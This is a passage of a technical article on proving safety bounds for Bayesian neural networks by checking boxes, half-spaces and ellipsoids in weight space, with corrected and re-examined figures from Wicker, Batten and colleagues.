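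Many narrow boxes can produce a misleadingly large figure in the same way. Suppose a posterior has 1,000 independent weights, and 10,000 boxes of half-width 0.1 all pass the check. Their correct total mass is below 10^−1,094. But the 10,000 draws of each weight spread over nearly its whole distribution, so the merged intervals miss only about 0.03% of each weight's probability. Multiplying over all 1,000 weights then gives an incorrect total of about 0.77.

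Batten and colleagues stress that the mistake is in the program and that the paper's pseudocode adds the masses of the boxes correctly. To confirm their reading, they asked two machine learning researchers to review the relevant lines without hinting that anything was wrong. Both independently found the same error.

### Published figures and corrected ones

In the 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues report lower bounds on P_safe for their 512-unit collision-avoidance network. One property requires the advice to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more to score highest throughout a range of encounters, and its bound is 0.9739 with interval propagation and 0.9798 with linear propagation. For the matching property about climbing, the bounds are 0.9701 and 0.9867. Two other properties each require that the network never gives one of these pieces of advice in a range where it would be wrong, and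 their bound is 0.9999 with either kind of propagation.

The input set T for the "descend" and "climb" properties consists of three separate boxes. Wicker and colleagues bound P_safe on each box and combine the results with the union bound, which is sound.

They also tested networks that classify handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, they report a lower bound above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. For two hidden layers of 512 units, they report a bound within 5% of the share of safe networks among 500 random draws.

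Batten and colleagues took six digit classifiers from that study and ran the same method with the sum corrected. Their figures are averages of the lower bound over test images:

| Hidden layers × units | Allowed change per pixel | Corrected mean lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26% |
| 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 22% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10% |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72% |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22% |
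| 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 0% |

The differences between these figures and the published ones can't be attributed to the error alone, although the allowed changes to the pixels are the same. Wicker and colleagues used interval propagation for the digits, while Batten and colleagues used linear propagation, which is usually tighter. Batten and colleagues also searched for the best half-width for each network and gave every method the same limited number of propagation runs per image. The tighter propagation and the search would tend to raise the corrected figures, while the limit on runs may have lowered them. The sets of images may also differ, since Batten and colleagues write that the 2020 paper averaged over 50 images, but that paper mentions 100. Isolating the effect of the error would require putting the same safe boxes through both formulas, and the table of Batten and colleagues contains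 only corrected results.

The published claim about the 2 × 256 network may still be true. A mean of 72% is compatible with a bound above 0.9 on more than half of the images, and two other details make this plausible. All six corrected figures are multiples of 2%, as they would be if the bound were close to either 0 or 1 on each of 50 images. The posteriors are also very narrow, with a standard deviation of about 10^−5 for the weights according to Batten and colleagues. Nearly every draw therefore gives almost the same network, and a box many standard deviations wide can still be safe.

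The claim about the 2 × 512 network looks much weaker after the correction. In 2020 the bound nearly matched the sampled share, but the corrected bounds average 22%, and most fall short of the sampled shares. The 2020 comparison with 500 draws was a sensible test, but it could have exposed the error only if the program's figure had been clearly above the sampled share. A figure that was too high but still below P_safe would have looked like a tight bound.

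Batten and colleagues did not rerun the collision-avoidance networks. The figures between 0.97 and 0.9999 may be close to the true values of P_safe, but the calculation behind them can overstate the mass of the safe boxes, so it does not prove them.

The corrected method still gave positive bounds on networks with more spread in their weights. Batten and colleagues trained two small digit classifiers whose weights had standard deviations of about 10^−3, a hundred times larger. The mean bound was 58.6% for the network with two layers of 50 units and an allowed change of 0.01, and 49.8% for the network with two layers of 150 units and an allowed change of 0.001. For a network trained on small colour photographs, with random weights only in the last three layers, the mean was 22%. In that test T contained only the unaltered photograph, so a range of inputs did not cause the low mean.

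### How the later papers treat overlap

In their 2023 preprint, Wicker and colleagues drop the merging step. Their pseudocode assumes that the sampled boxes are disjoint, and for boxes that overlap they refer to the Bonferroni bound. The version published in 2024 does the same. This removes the doubt about merging, since both the plain sum over disjoint boxes and the Bonferroni bound are sound. The 2024 version also links to a different code repository from the one that contained the error, so that error is no evidence against the new results, though the new code could have errors of its own.

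The boxes in the 2023 paper's collision avoidance experiment cannot be assumed to be disjoint. For each input region, Wicker and colleagues draw five boxes with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations, for networks they describe as having about 5,000 parameters. By the formula above, two such boxes overlap with probability 0.13, so on average 1.3 of the 10 pairs overlap before any check. The program therefore needs the correction for overlap.

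More seriously, the reported bounds appear too high for these settings. Each network has 125 hidden units and five outputs, so its last layer alone has 625 weights. A normally distributed weight lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9876, and an interval of the same width centred anywhere else has a lower probability. So no box can have a mass above 0.9876^625, or about 0.0004, and five boxes together can have at most 0.002. Yet the paper reports a lower bound above 0.98 for 74% of 1.8 million input regions. The way overlap is handled cannot explain a difference this large. Either the boxes in those runs were much wider than the paper states, or the program overstated their mass.

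## Why does the bound fall back towards zero in large networks?

The mass of a weight box is the product of one factor per random weight, and every factor is below 1. With thousands of weights, the product is tiny unless the box is very wide, and a very wide box usually contains unsafe weight vectors.

### A cap on the mass of one box

Suppose that n weights are independent and normal, and that a box lets each of them vary by λ standard deviations either side of its centre. Let p(λ) be the probability that a weight falls within λ standard deviations of its mean, which is the most that an interval of this width can have: 0.683 for λ = 1, 0.954 for λ = 2 and 0.9973 for λ = 3. The weights are independent, so

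mass of the box ≤ p(λ)^n.

Batten and colleagues use this formula to show that the bound shrinks exponentially towards zero as the number of parameters grows. With λ = 3, the mass is at most 0.067 for 1,000 weights, 2 × 10^−12 for 10,000, and about 10^−117 for 100,000.

Only a box centred on the posterior mean reaches the cap. The sample-and-widen method centres its boxes on random draws, so they have much less mass. The difference between two draws of a weight has √2 times the standard deviation of a single draw, so the average mass of such a box is p(λ/√2)^n. For λ = 3 and 1,000 weights, that is about 10^−15.

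Adding boxes to raise the bound is impractical in large networks, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights n. The total mass of k boxes is at most k·p(λ)^n, so a lower bound of one half needs at least 0.5/p(λ)^n boxes. At λ = 3, that is at least 275 billion boxes for a network with 10,000 weights, and more than 10^117 for one with 100,000. The interval program that checked 10,500 boxes in 136 seconds would take over a century to check 275 billion.

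For boxes of fixed half-width under a diagonal normal posterior, the number of boxes needed to keep the same error grows exponentially with the number of weights, which itself grows roughly quadratically when neighbouring layers widen together. Wicker and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write in their 2023 paper that the number of samples has to grow quadratically with the number of hidden neurons.

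### How much wider does a box have to be?

One can instead widen the box until its mass is one half. For a box centred on the mean, this requires p(λ) = 2^(−1/n), which gives the half-widths in the middle column.

| Random weights | Half-width for mass 0.5 | Half-width for mass 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.39 | 4.42 |
| 10,000 | 3.98 | 4.89 |
| 100,000 | 4.50 | 5.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96 | 5.73 |

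A thousand times as many weights need a box only 46% wider, because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly. A box around a random draw has to be √2 times as wide as the one in the table to have the same mass on average. For a million weights and a mass of one half, that is a half-width of about 7 standard deviations. A single box with a half-width of 8 would have enough mass for almost any network, but every network in the box also has to be safe.

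### A model that can be solved exactly

A linear model shows how severe this requirement is. Let the output be the sum of n weights,

f = w1 + w2 + … + wn,

where the weights are independent and normal, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let f be safe if it is at least 0. One can think of f as the correct class's score minus another class's score, computed from hidden units that all have the value 1.

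The variances of independent weights add, so f is normal with mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n. Let m be the mean of f divided by its standard deviation, so m = μ√n/σ. Then P_safe = Φ(m). At m = 3, P_safe is 0.9987 for any n.

Now take a box centred on the mean with half-width λ. The lowest output in the box occurs at the corner where every weight is λ standard deviations below its mean, and it equals n(μ − λσ). The box is safe only if this is at least 0, which means μ ≥ λσ, or

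m ≥ λ√n.

With 10,000 weights, a box with half the mass has λ = 3.98, so it is safe only if m ≥ 398. High weights don't make the network unsafe in this model, so we can require only that each weight is at least μ − λσ. A box with half the mass then has λ = 3.81 and is safe only if m ≥ 381. The true P_safe is already 0.9987 at m = 3.

A safe box can also be off-centre, or wider for some weights than for others. The best such box is open at the top, and its lower ends must add up to at least 0. Since the logarithm of Φ is concave, the mass is greatest when all the lower ends are 0. It is then Φ(m/√n)^n, which is Φ(3/√n)^n at m = 3.

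| Weights | True P_safe at m = 3 | Mass of the best safe box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9987 | 0.9987 |
| 4 | 0.9987 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.9987 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.9987 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.9987 | 10^−21 |
| 10,000 | 0.9987 | 10^−2,908 |

With 10,000 weights, a bound of one half would take more than 10^2,907 boxes, whatever their shape. Five hundred random draws would typically give a statistical bound of about 0.99.

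### The corner that random draws never reach

The bound falls because the box has a corner where every weight is off in the harmful direction. In a random draw, some weights are too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancel. The sum of n errors is typically around σ√n, but at the corner it is λσn. The ratio of the second to the first, λ√n, is the requirement on m.

In the box with half the mass and 10,000 weights, f at the corner is 398 of its own standard deviations below its mean. A random draw gives an f this low with probability about 10^−34,400. Even the probability that all 10,000 weights fall below their means is only 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010. But a box gives each weight its own interval regardless of the other weights, so it always includes the corner. A sound method must reject a box with an unsafe corner.

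The required m grows mostly because of the √n factor. Going from 1,000 weights to a million raises the necessary half-width from 3.39 to 4.96, but it raises the required m from 107 to about 4,960.

The weights in the model all matter equally, which is the worst case. If weight i has standard deviation σ_i and is multiplied by an input x_i, the factor √n becomes

Σ σ_i|x_i| / √(Σ σ_i²x_i²).

This equals √n when all the terms σ_i|x_i| are equal and is close to 1 when one weight accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. So a network loses less than its size suggests if its uncertainty is concentrated in a few weights.

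Batten and colleagues describe two limitations related to network size. With more parameters, verifying single large boxes becomes more important and verifying many boxes becomes less effective. Bound propagation also becomes looser in larger networks. They suggest that tighter verification would alleviate both problems. It would help with the second, but the linear model shows a limit to how much it can help with the first. Interval propagation is already exact in that model, because each weight enters the sum once, and the corner really is unsafe, so even a perfect verifier would reject the same boxes.

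Real networks have both problems, because the weights of one layer multiply errors from the layers before it. On digit classifiers, Wicker and colleagues measured the largest input change for which they could certify safety and the smallest for which they could certify a lack of safety. The gap widened as they made the networks wider or deeper, which they attribute to looser propagation and the larger number of weights. In *BNN-DP* (2023), Adams, Patanè and colleagues judge that partitioning weight space suits only small networks or posteriors with small variance. Their method works through the network layer by layer and bounds the averaged prediction instead of P_safe.

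### The aircraft results of 2023

The cap also lets us check published bounds against the settings that produced them. In the 2023 collision avoidance experiment by Wicker and colleagues, the cap rules out the reported bounds even if we count only the last layer's weights, and counting all the weights makes the mismatch far larger. Each network chooses one of five answers: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Wicker and colleagues trained 40 networks on 40 parts of the data. They called an input region safe if the lower bound on P_safe was above 0.98 and unsafe if the upper bound was below 0.05.

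They certified 74% of regions as safe and report 20.6% as unsafe and 5.9% as neither. Strong turns had the lowest share of safe regions, at 53.4% for left and 55.0% for right, perhaps because the training data contained fewer examples of them. They suggest that regulators could use such a table to decide whether a system is ready for deployment.

With four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs, each network has 1,255 weights and biases. The figure of about 5,000 parameters in the paper's introduction would make the cap lower still. A box with the stated half-width of 2.5 standard deviations has mass at most

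0.98758^1255 ≈ 1.5 × 10^−7,

so the five boxes per region together have less than 10^−6. Since their centres are random draws, the average total is only about 10^−43. The unsafe verdicts have the same problem, because an upper bound below 0.05 requires unsafe boxes with a total mass above 0.95.

The same arithmetic applies to the paper's other experiments with normal posteriors, if all the weights are random:

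| Task | Weights | Boxes × half-width | Most mass they can have | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,255 | 5 × 2.5 | 8 × 10^−7 | P_safe above 0.98 in 74% of regions |
| Strength of concrete | 1,001 | 10 × 2 | 6 × 10^−20 | P_safe above 0.7 for input changes up to about 0.03 |
| Digits | 101,770 | 5 × 2.5 | below 10^−551 | average above 0.5 for pixel changes up to 0.075 |
| Traffic signs | 471,000 | 3 × 3 | below 10^−552 | average at least 0.81 for one sign |

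The last two rows concern the averaged prediction. Its lower bound takes the class probability to be 0 for weights outside the boxes, so the bound can't exceed the boxes' total posterior mass. The guarantee of 0.81 for the 50 km/h sign is therefore as hard to reconcile with the stated settings as the aircraft results.

The cause of the mismatch isn't clear from the arithmetic, but it may be that "margin" means something else. The paper's experiments give the margin in standard deviations, but its pseudocode, like the 2020 pseudocode, multiplies it by the variance, and its main text adds it to each weight as a plain number. Multiplying by the variance would probably make the boxes narrower here, because the prior variance was only 0.5. Boxes that extend 2.5 either side of each weight could cover nearly all the mass, but weights of the size this prior favours could then change sign, so few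 boxes would pass the check.

Two other candidates also fail to explain the aircraft figures. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs no box width, but the table's running time is for the normal approximation. With the merging error in the 2020 program, five boxes of this width would give about 0.09 on average, which is far too large for a sound bound but far below 0.98.

The boxes may have been wider than stated. Five boxes that cover 98% of the mass need a half-width of at least 3.2 even in the best arrangement, and a single box around a random draw needs about 6.1. Boxes this wide could pass the check if the posteriors were narrow.

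In the 2024 version, Wicker and colleagues leave the table of 1.8 million regions out of the main text. They report average bounds over 1,000 test examples for several margins and numbers of samples, and find that a single box with a suitable margin can give a lower bound of about 0.8 on P_safe. With 1,255 weights, a bound that high requires a half-width of at least 3.75 standard deviations, so the result is consistent with the cap if the margin was large enough. They don't revisit the earlier percentages. Rerunning the 2023 code and recording the width of each box in standard deviations would show where the discrepancy comes from. Until then, the 74% figure isn't a reliable guarantee.

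### Why some digit classifiers still get high bounds

The corrected bounds of Batten and colleagues reach 72% on digit classifiers, even though those networks have hundreds of thousands of weights. The cap allows this because a box with a half-width of 7 standard deviations contains nearly all the posterior mass. Boxes that wide can pass the check because the standard deviations are only about 10^−5.

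A classifier with one hidden layer of 512 units has about 407,000 weights and biases. A centred box containing half the posterior mass has a half-width of 4.79 standard deviations in each weight. The difference between two class scores depends on 1,024 weights in the last layer. If all hidden units have the value 1, the worst corner of the box shifts this difference by 1,024 × 4.79 ≈ 4,900 standard deviations of a single weight, while a random draw typically shifts it by about 32.

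| Standard deviation of each weight | Shift at the worst corner | Typical shift in a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 0.049 | 0.0003 |
| 10^−3 | 4.9 | 0.03 |

If the correct class leads by 1, the last layer's corner does not change the answer in the first case but changes it in the second, although random draws almost never change the answer in either case. The first layer adds further shifts.

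In the linear model, dividing σ by 100 multiplies m by 100. With 10,000 weights, σ = 10^−5 and a mean output of 0.4 give m = 400, which is enough for a box with half the mass. But the probability that a drawn network is unsafe is then about 10^−34,700. So when all the weights matter equally, one large box works only if the randomness of the weights has practically no effect on safety.

The results for individual images fit this explanation. Batten and colleagues computed the bound for each image that the classifier with one hidden layer of 256 units classified correctly, using boxes that they enlarged step by step. For 89.1% of these images, the bound was above 99.9% or below 0.1%, much as it would be for a single fixed network.

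Even with these narrow posteriors, the mean bound for networks with two hidden layers fell from 72% to 0% as the width rose from 256 to 1,024 units. Accuracy also fell, from 92% to 68%. When nearly every sampled network misclassifies an image, P_safe is close to zero, and so is any valid lower bound. Part of the decline therefore comes from the larger networks' lower accuracy, and the rest comes from the method.

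The two classifiers with standard deviations near 10^−3 are a harder test. The smaller one has about 42,000 weights and biases, yet its mean bound was 58.6%. To contain half the posterior mass on average, a box around a random draw needs a half-width of about 6.1 standard deviations, which lets every weight move by about 0.006 in either direction. Many boxes of this size must have passed the check. These posteriors are still narrow compared with the prior, which had a standard deviation of 1.

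Batten and colleagues also attacked all the classifiers with pixel changes of up to 0.05. The two broader posteriors still classified 70% and 54% of the images correctly, against at most 42% for the six narrow ones. Batten and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger standard deviations, though the networks also differ in size and training. If they are right, increasing the weight uncertainty can make a network more resistant to attack but its safety harder to prove with boxes.

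## Which larger or differently shaped sets capture more probability?

A box with almost no posterior mass gives a bound near zero even if every network in it is safe. To capture more mass, we can widen each box as far as possible without including unsafe networks. We can also use sets such as half-spaces and balls, which leave out the corner where every weight deviates in the harmful direction.

### Boxes that grow

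The sample-and-widen method gives every box the same half-width λ. But an image that the network classifies easily leaves room for wide boxes, while a borderline image may allow only narrow ones. Batten and colleagues therefore let each box find its own size. Their simpler algorithm, pure iterative expansion, works like this:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Put a box of half-width λ around it and check the box by bound propagation.
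3. If the box passes, try half-widths 2λ, 3λ and so on until one fails.
4. Keep the largest box that passed and go on to the next draw.
5. After the last draw, compute the mass of the union of the boxes kept.

In the two-weight example, take the draw (−0.8, 0.3) and λ = 0.25. The box passes up to a half-width of 1.25, where the worst corner is (0.45, 1.55) and the output is 0.70. It stops growing there because at 1.5 the worst corner is (0.7, 1.8), with an output of 1.26. Growing the half-width from 0.25 to 1.25 raises the box's probability mass from 0.027 to 0.502.

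Growing boxes provably capture at least as much probability as fixed boxes from the same draws. For each draw, the growing algorithm checks the fixed box first. If that box passes, the algorithm keeps it or a larger box that contains it, and if it fails, both methods keep nothing. The union of the grown boxes therefore contains the union of the fixed ones. The proof compares exact masses of unions, so it doesn't cover a program that uses the Bonferroni bound, which can decrease when boxes grow and overlap more. The comparison also assumes equal numbers of draws, not equal numbers of checks, and a growing box needs several checks per draw.

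### Growing further where the gradient allows

Pure expansion widens every weight's interval at the same rate on both sides, so one harmful direction can stop the growth in all the others. Gradient-guided expansion, the second algorithm of Batten and colleagues, reduces this problem. For each drawn network, it computes how the safety score (for example, the correct class's score minus a rival's) changes as each weight increases. If the score rises with a weight, the box extends further above that weight than below it, by a user-chosen factor 1 + ρ. If the score falls, the box extends further below. If the gradient is zero, as for a weight that feeds an inactive ReLU, the box extends further on both sides.

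The table compares the three methods on the four draws used earlier, with λ = 0.25 and ρ = 1.

| Drawn weights | Fixed box | Pure expansion | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.3) | 0.027 | 0.502 | 0.359 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | 0.035 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| (1.6, 1.2) | discarded | discarded | discarded |
| Union | 0.084 | 0.687 | 0.627 |
| Checks | 4 | 14 | 9 |

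At (1, 0.5), the output rises with both weights, so the gradient-guided box extends further down in both than the pure-expansion box and has more than twice its mass. At (−0.8, 0.3), the inner ReLU is inactive and the gradient is zero, so the box grows in steps of 0.5 on every side. It stops at a half-width of 1 because the next step, to 1.5, would exceed the size that pure expansion reached. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that neither algorithm always beats the other, and note that too large a ρ can push the box into the unsafe region.

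They also state that gradient-guided expansion never does worse than fixed boxes from the same draws, and describe the proof as similar to the one for pure expansion. The claim is false as printed. The first gradient-guided box is larger than the fixed box, so it can fail where the fixed box passes. For example, with λ = 1.25, the fixed box around (−0.8, 0.3) passes and has mass 0.502. With ρ = 0.2, the first gradient-guided box has half-width 1.5 and fails, so the algorithm keeps nothing. Checking the fixed box first would restore the guarantee but add one check per draw.

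The gradient describes the network only near the drawn weights, since ReLUs switch on and off further away. A misleading gradient can produce a box with less mass, but it can't make the bound unsound, because the program still checks every box.

### What growth gained in practice

Batten and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of propagation runs per image, so the fixed boxes could use many more draws. The figures are mean lower bounds on P_safe, in per cent. All the networks classify handwritten digits except the last, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 colour photographs.

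| Network (hidden layers × units) | Fixed boxes | Pure expansion | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1 × 256 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| 1 × 512 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 × 256 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 × 512 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 2 × 1024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 × 50, broader posterior | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| 2 × 150, broader posterior | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
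| Convolutional, last three layers random | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

Growing the boxes more than doubled the bound for the three networks with one hidden layer and helped much less elsewhere. Using the gradient helped most on the convolutional network. For one photograph, pure expansion gave a bound of 36.5%, and a ρ of 0.2 raised it to 97.8%. The gradient helps less when images are easy for any box or too hard for any box, as most are on the 1 × 256 network. On the convolutional network, 68.6% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. Computing the gradient added at most 3.3% to the running time.

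With pure expansion on the digit networks, the bound became noticeable after eight steps and reached its maximum within 13. The product formula predicts this sudden rise. With 100,000 random weights, a box centred on the mean has mass 0.002 at a half-width of 4 standard deviations and 0.94 at 5. Expansion succeeds if the network stays safe across that range, and otherwise yields almost nothing. A larger λ could reach the range in fewer steps, but Batten and colleagues advise against it because the coarser steps stop further from the edge of the safe set and require another search for a good λ.

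For most of the networks, the bounds from grown boxes are still below the share of sampled networks that interval propagation proves safe individually. Grown boxes also have the same exponential cap as fixed ones.

### How exact could the check of a box be?

Each step in growing a box of weights depends on bound propagation, which may reject a safe box. The difficulty of an exact check depends on whether the network reuses its weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that, for ReLU networks that may use one weight in several places, deciding whether a whole box of weights is safe is ∀ℝ-complete, even if a single linear inequality defines the output condition. This makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real values of its variables. It is at least as hard as deciding safety for fixed weights,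 and researchers generally believe it is harder.

The result is consistent with the encoding described earlier, which is exact only if the network uses each weight once. The hardness proof relies on weights being reused, so for fully connected layers, checking a box is no harder in principle than checking one network, although it takes longer in practice. Convolutional layers reuse their weights, so they fall under the harder case.

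*SafeAdapt* (2026) uses a growing box to update a trained control policy without losing its safety. It computes the largest box centred on the policy's parameters within which every policy acts safely in a given set of states. A policy acts safely in a state if its most probable action there is safe. Because this condition switches abruptly between true and false, the method instead uses the total probability of the safe actions, which changes smoothly. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(M + 1), at least one of them has probability above 1/(M + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. This box doesn't have to capture any probability. In a Bayesian network, the box with the largest volume need not have the largest mass, because the mass also depends on where the posterior is concentrated.

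### Boxes for averaged weights

Averaging the weights of several independent networks makes the posterior narrower, so a box of the same size holds more of its probability. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026) bounds P_safe for such averages. In one-shot federated learning, several clients train on private data, each sends its result to a server once, and the server combines the results. Here, each client has a diagonal normal posterior, and the deployed network is the weighted average of one draw from each posterior.

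Averages of safe networks can be unsafe, because the safe set isn't convex. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore have each client propose disjoint boxes. They then take one box from each client, average the boxes' endpoints, and check the averaged box. If it passes, they add the product of the client boxes' masses to the bound. The sum is correct even if the averaged boxes overlap, because the combinations of client boxes they come from are disjoint.

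On handwritten digits and images of clothing, these bounds ranged from 22.51% to 46.89%. When Mohammadi and colleagues instead placed boxes directly on the server's distribution, the bounds ranged from 72.05% to 91.39%. The direct figures include a second way of combining the clients, which multiplies their densities and so gives a different distribution of networks. But multiplying the clients' probability masses also discards a lot of probability. For example, suppose four clients have the same standard deviation for a single weight, and each uses an interval of one standard deviation either side of its mean. All four draws land in their intervals with probability 0.683⁴ = 0.217. The averaged interval is just as wide, but the average of the four draws has half the standard deviation, so it lands there with probability 0.954. This difference compounds over many weights.

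Their check also bounds each class's score separately, then compares the correct class's lowest score with each rival's highest. Building the comparison into the last layer, as in the earlier example of two classes that share a hidden unit, could raise the bounds.

### Half-spaces when only the last layer is random

Suppose all the layers except the last have fixed weights, as in the last-layer Laplace approximation. For a fixed input, the activations z that enter the last layer are then fixed numbers. Let the output be w·z, the sum of the products of the random weights and their activations, and let it be safe if it is at least 0. The safe weights form a half-space, the part of weight space on one side of a flat boundary. If the weights are independent and normal, w·z is normal too, so the mass of the half-space is a single normal probability:

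P_safe = Φ( Σ μ_i z_i / √(Σ σ_i² z_i²) ).

The linear model used earlier, a sum of n random weights, is the case where every activation is 1. At m = 3, the half-space gives the true value of 0.9987 for any number of weights, while the best box for 10,000 weights has mass 10^−2,908. If the weights are correlated with covariance matrix Σ, the denominator becomes √(zᵀΣz) and nothing else changes.

A classifier with ten classes needs nine such inequalities, one for each incorrect class. By the union bound, P_safe is at least 1 minus the sum of their failure probabilities, even though the nine comparisons share the weights of the correct class. If all nine have m = 3, the bound is 1 − 9 × 0.00135 = 0.988.

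If T contains a range of inputs, z varies. Bound propagation through the fixed layers gives a box Z that contains every activation vector that T can produce. A weight vector is certainly safe if w·z is at least 0 for every z in Z. Each z defines a half-space, and the vectors that satisfy all of them form a convex set, because an intersection of half-spaces is always convex. The lowest output over Z occurs at a corner, where each activation takes its lower end if its weight is positive and its upper end if the weight is negative:

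g(w) = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i),

where l_i and u_i are the ends of activation i's range. Checking one weight vector is then a single sum, although Z has 2^64 corners for a layer of 64 units. The set can be smaller than the true safe set, since Z may include activations that no input in T produces.

The mass of this convex set has no simple formula, but a standard inequality for normal variables bounds it. If a function of independent standard normal variables changes by at most L times the distance moved, the probability that it falls t or more below its mean is at most exp(−t²/2L²). For 64 weights, each with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, and activations between 0.9 and 1.1, the mean of g is 5.65 and L is 0.88, so the probability that g is negative is at most about 10^−9.

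### Balls, boxes and half-spaces compared

A ball in weight space, or an ellipsoid if the standard deviations differ, is another alternative to a box. Take all weight vectors within distance R of the mean, measuring each weight in its own standard deviations. The lowest output over this set is

Σ μ_i z_i − R·√(Σ σ_i² z_i²).

The ellipsoid is therefore safe if R is no larger than the smallest value of m, the mean output divided by its standard deviation, over all z in Z. Its mass is the probability that the sum of the squares of n standard normal variables is at most R², which statistical software computes directly. This also works when the weights are correlated, because the covariance matrix can set the ellipsoid's shape, whereas computing the mass of a box then requires numerical integration.

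For the 64 weights above, the results are very different:

| Safe set | Activations covered | Mass it proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | All equal to 1 | 1 − 6 × 10^−16 |
| Convex set, by the inequality | All of Z | at least 1 − 10^−9 |
| Ellipsoid | All of Z | 0.50 |
| Best box | All of Z | 0.000016 |

Finding the ellipsoid's radius of 7.96 takes some optimisation. Dividing the lowest mean output by the highest standard deviation is quicker and also sound, but it gives a radius of 6.55 and cuts the mass to 0.02. The best box consists of all vectors with no negative weights.

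Ellipsoids still require a larger m as n grows. Most of the mass of a normal distribution with n weights lies about √n standard deviations from the mean, so an ellipsoid needs R ≈ √n. For 10,000 weights in the linear model, capturing half the mass requires m ≥ 100 for an ellipsoid, m ≥ 381 for a box that is open at the top, and only m ≥ 0 for a half-space. Like the box, the ellipsoid includes a point where every weight deviates in the harmful direction, but by one standard deviation each instead of nearly four.

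We can find safe balls, like safe boxes, even when every layer is random. Evans and Tanner's formula gives a distance that the weights must move before a prediction can change, so it describes a safe ball for a network with any number of layers. With 10,000 weights, each with standard deviation 0.001, a typical draw lies 0.1 from the mean. A ball of radius 0.098 contains about 0.2% of the probability, and one of radius 0.102 contains about 99.8%. A safe ball therefore gives a useful bound only if we can prove a radius of about 0.1 or more.

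Half-spaces can also help in the first layer. For a fixed input, each first-layer unit receives a weighted sum of normal weights, which is itself normal. Batten and colleagues' 2 × 50 digit classifier has 39,250 weights and biases in its first layer but only 50 such sums. Limiting every weight to within three standard deviations of its mean keeps at most 10^−46 of the first layer's probability mass, while limiting every sum to within three of its own standard deviations keeps 0.87. Each limit on a sum defines a slab in weight space, the region between two parallel flat boundaries.

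This partly fails when T contains many inputs, because each input has its own slabs and a safe weight vector must be safe for all of them. For a small range of inputs, one could also limit the total absolute weight entering each unit, which restricts how much the unit's weighted sum can change. The sound bounds on P_safe described so far all use boxes, which are easier to propagate through several random layers.

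### Counting the mass left over

The bounds on P_safe simply ignore the weights outside the boxes. A bound on the averaged prediction can't do that, because every weight vector contributes to the average. Wicker and colleagues handle this in their 2023 paper by dividing weight space into disjoint cells J_1, …, J_k and a remainder. The averaged probability of a class is then at least

Σ P(J_i) · (lowest class probability in J_i over T) + 0 · (1 − Σ P(J_i)),

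where P(J_i) is the mass of cell i. The second term gives the remainder the worst value a probability can have. For an upper bound, one takes the highest class probability in each cell and gives the remainder 1.

Suppose three cells have masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the lowest class probabilities in them are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The lower bound is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.68. If the highest class probabilities are 0.98, 0.9 and 0.6, the upper bound is 0.49 + 0.27 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.92, where the final 0.1 is the mass outside the three cells. The third cell adds 0.02 to the lower bound even though its networks may give the wrong answer, whereas a bound on P_safe would discard it.

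Sampled weight vectors give vacuous bounds here too, as they do for P_safe. If each cell is a single vector, every P(J_i) is zero under a continuous posterior and the remainder has mass 1. The bounds on the averaged probability are then 0 and 1, even if each sampled network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 everywhere in T. In regression, any remainder of positive mass makes the bounds infinite, because the output of a network with normally distributed weights has no largest or smallest value. Some methods therefore cut off the tails of the posterior.

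The formula can also be used to check published results, because the upper and lower bounds differ by at least the mass of the remainder. For the collision-avoidance networks with a normal posterior, Wicker and colleagues report an average difference of 0.08 and a largest difference of about 0.16, so the cells must hold at least about 84% of the mass in every case. But the five boxes of half-width 2.5 that they describe would hold less than a millionth of it, the same mismatch as in their figures for P_safe. The networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo leave no remainder, because their posterior is a finite list of vectors. Their bounds still differ by 0.11 on average and by 0.72 in one case, and this looseness comes from bound propagation over T and from disagreement between the sampled networks.

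### Bounding layer by layer

BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, bounds the averaged prediction without cutting up weight space at all. It relies on the independence of the weights in different layers, which lets one average over the layers one at a time, starting from the last. Let h be the quantity to average, for example the output itself or the probability of a class. For a network with K hidden layers, define

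V_K(z) = average of h over the last layer's weights, given that its input is z,

V_{k−1}(z) = average of V_k over the weights of the layer before, given that its input is z.

Each V is an ordinary function without any randomness, and V_0(x) is the network's averaged prediction at x.

In the two-weight example, we can calculate the averaged output exactly in two steps, without cells. Given an activation z ≥ 0, the average of ReLU(w2·z) over w2 is z/√(2π), or 0.399z. The activation is ReLU(w1·x), which averages 0.399x over w1 for positive x. The averaged output is therefore 0.399² · x = 0.159x, which lies between 0.143 and 0.175 for x between 0.9 and 1.1.

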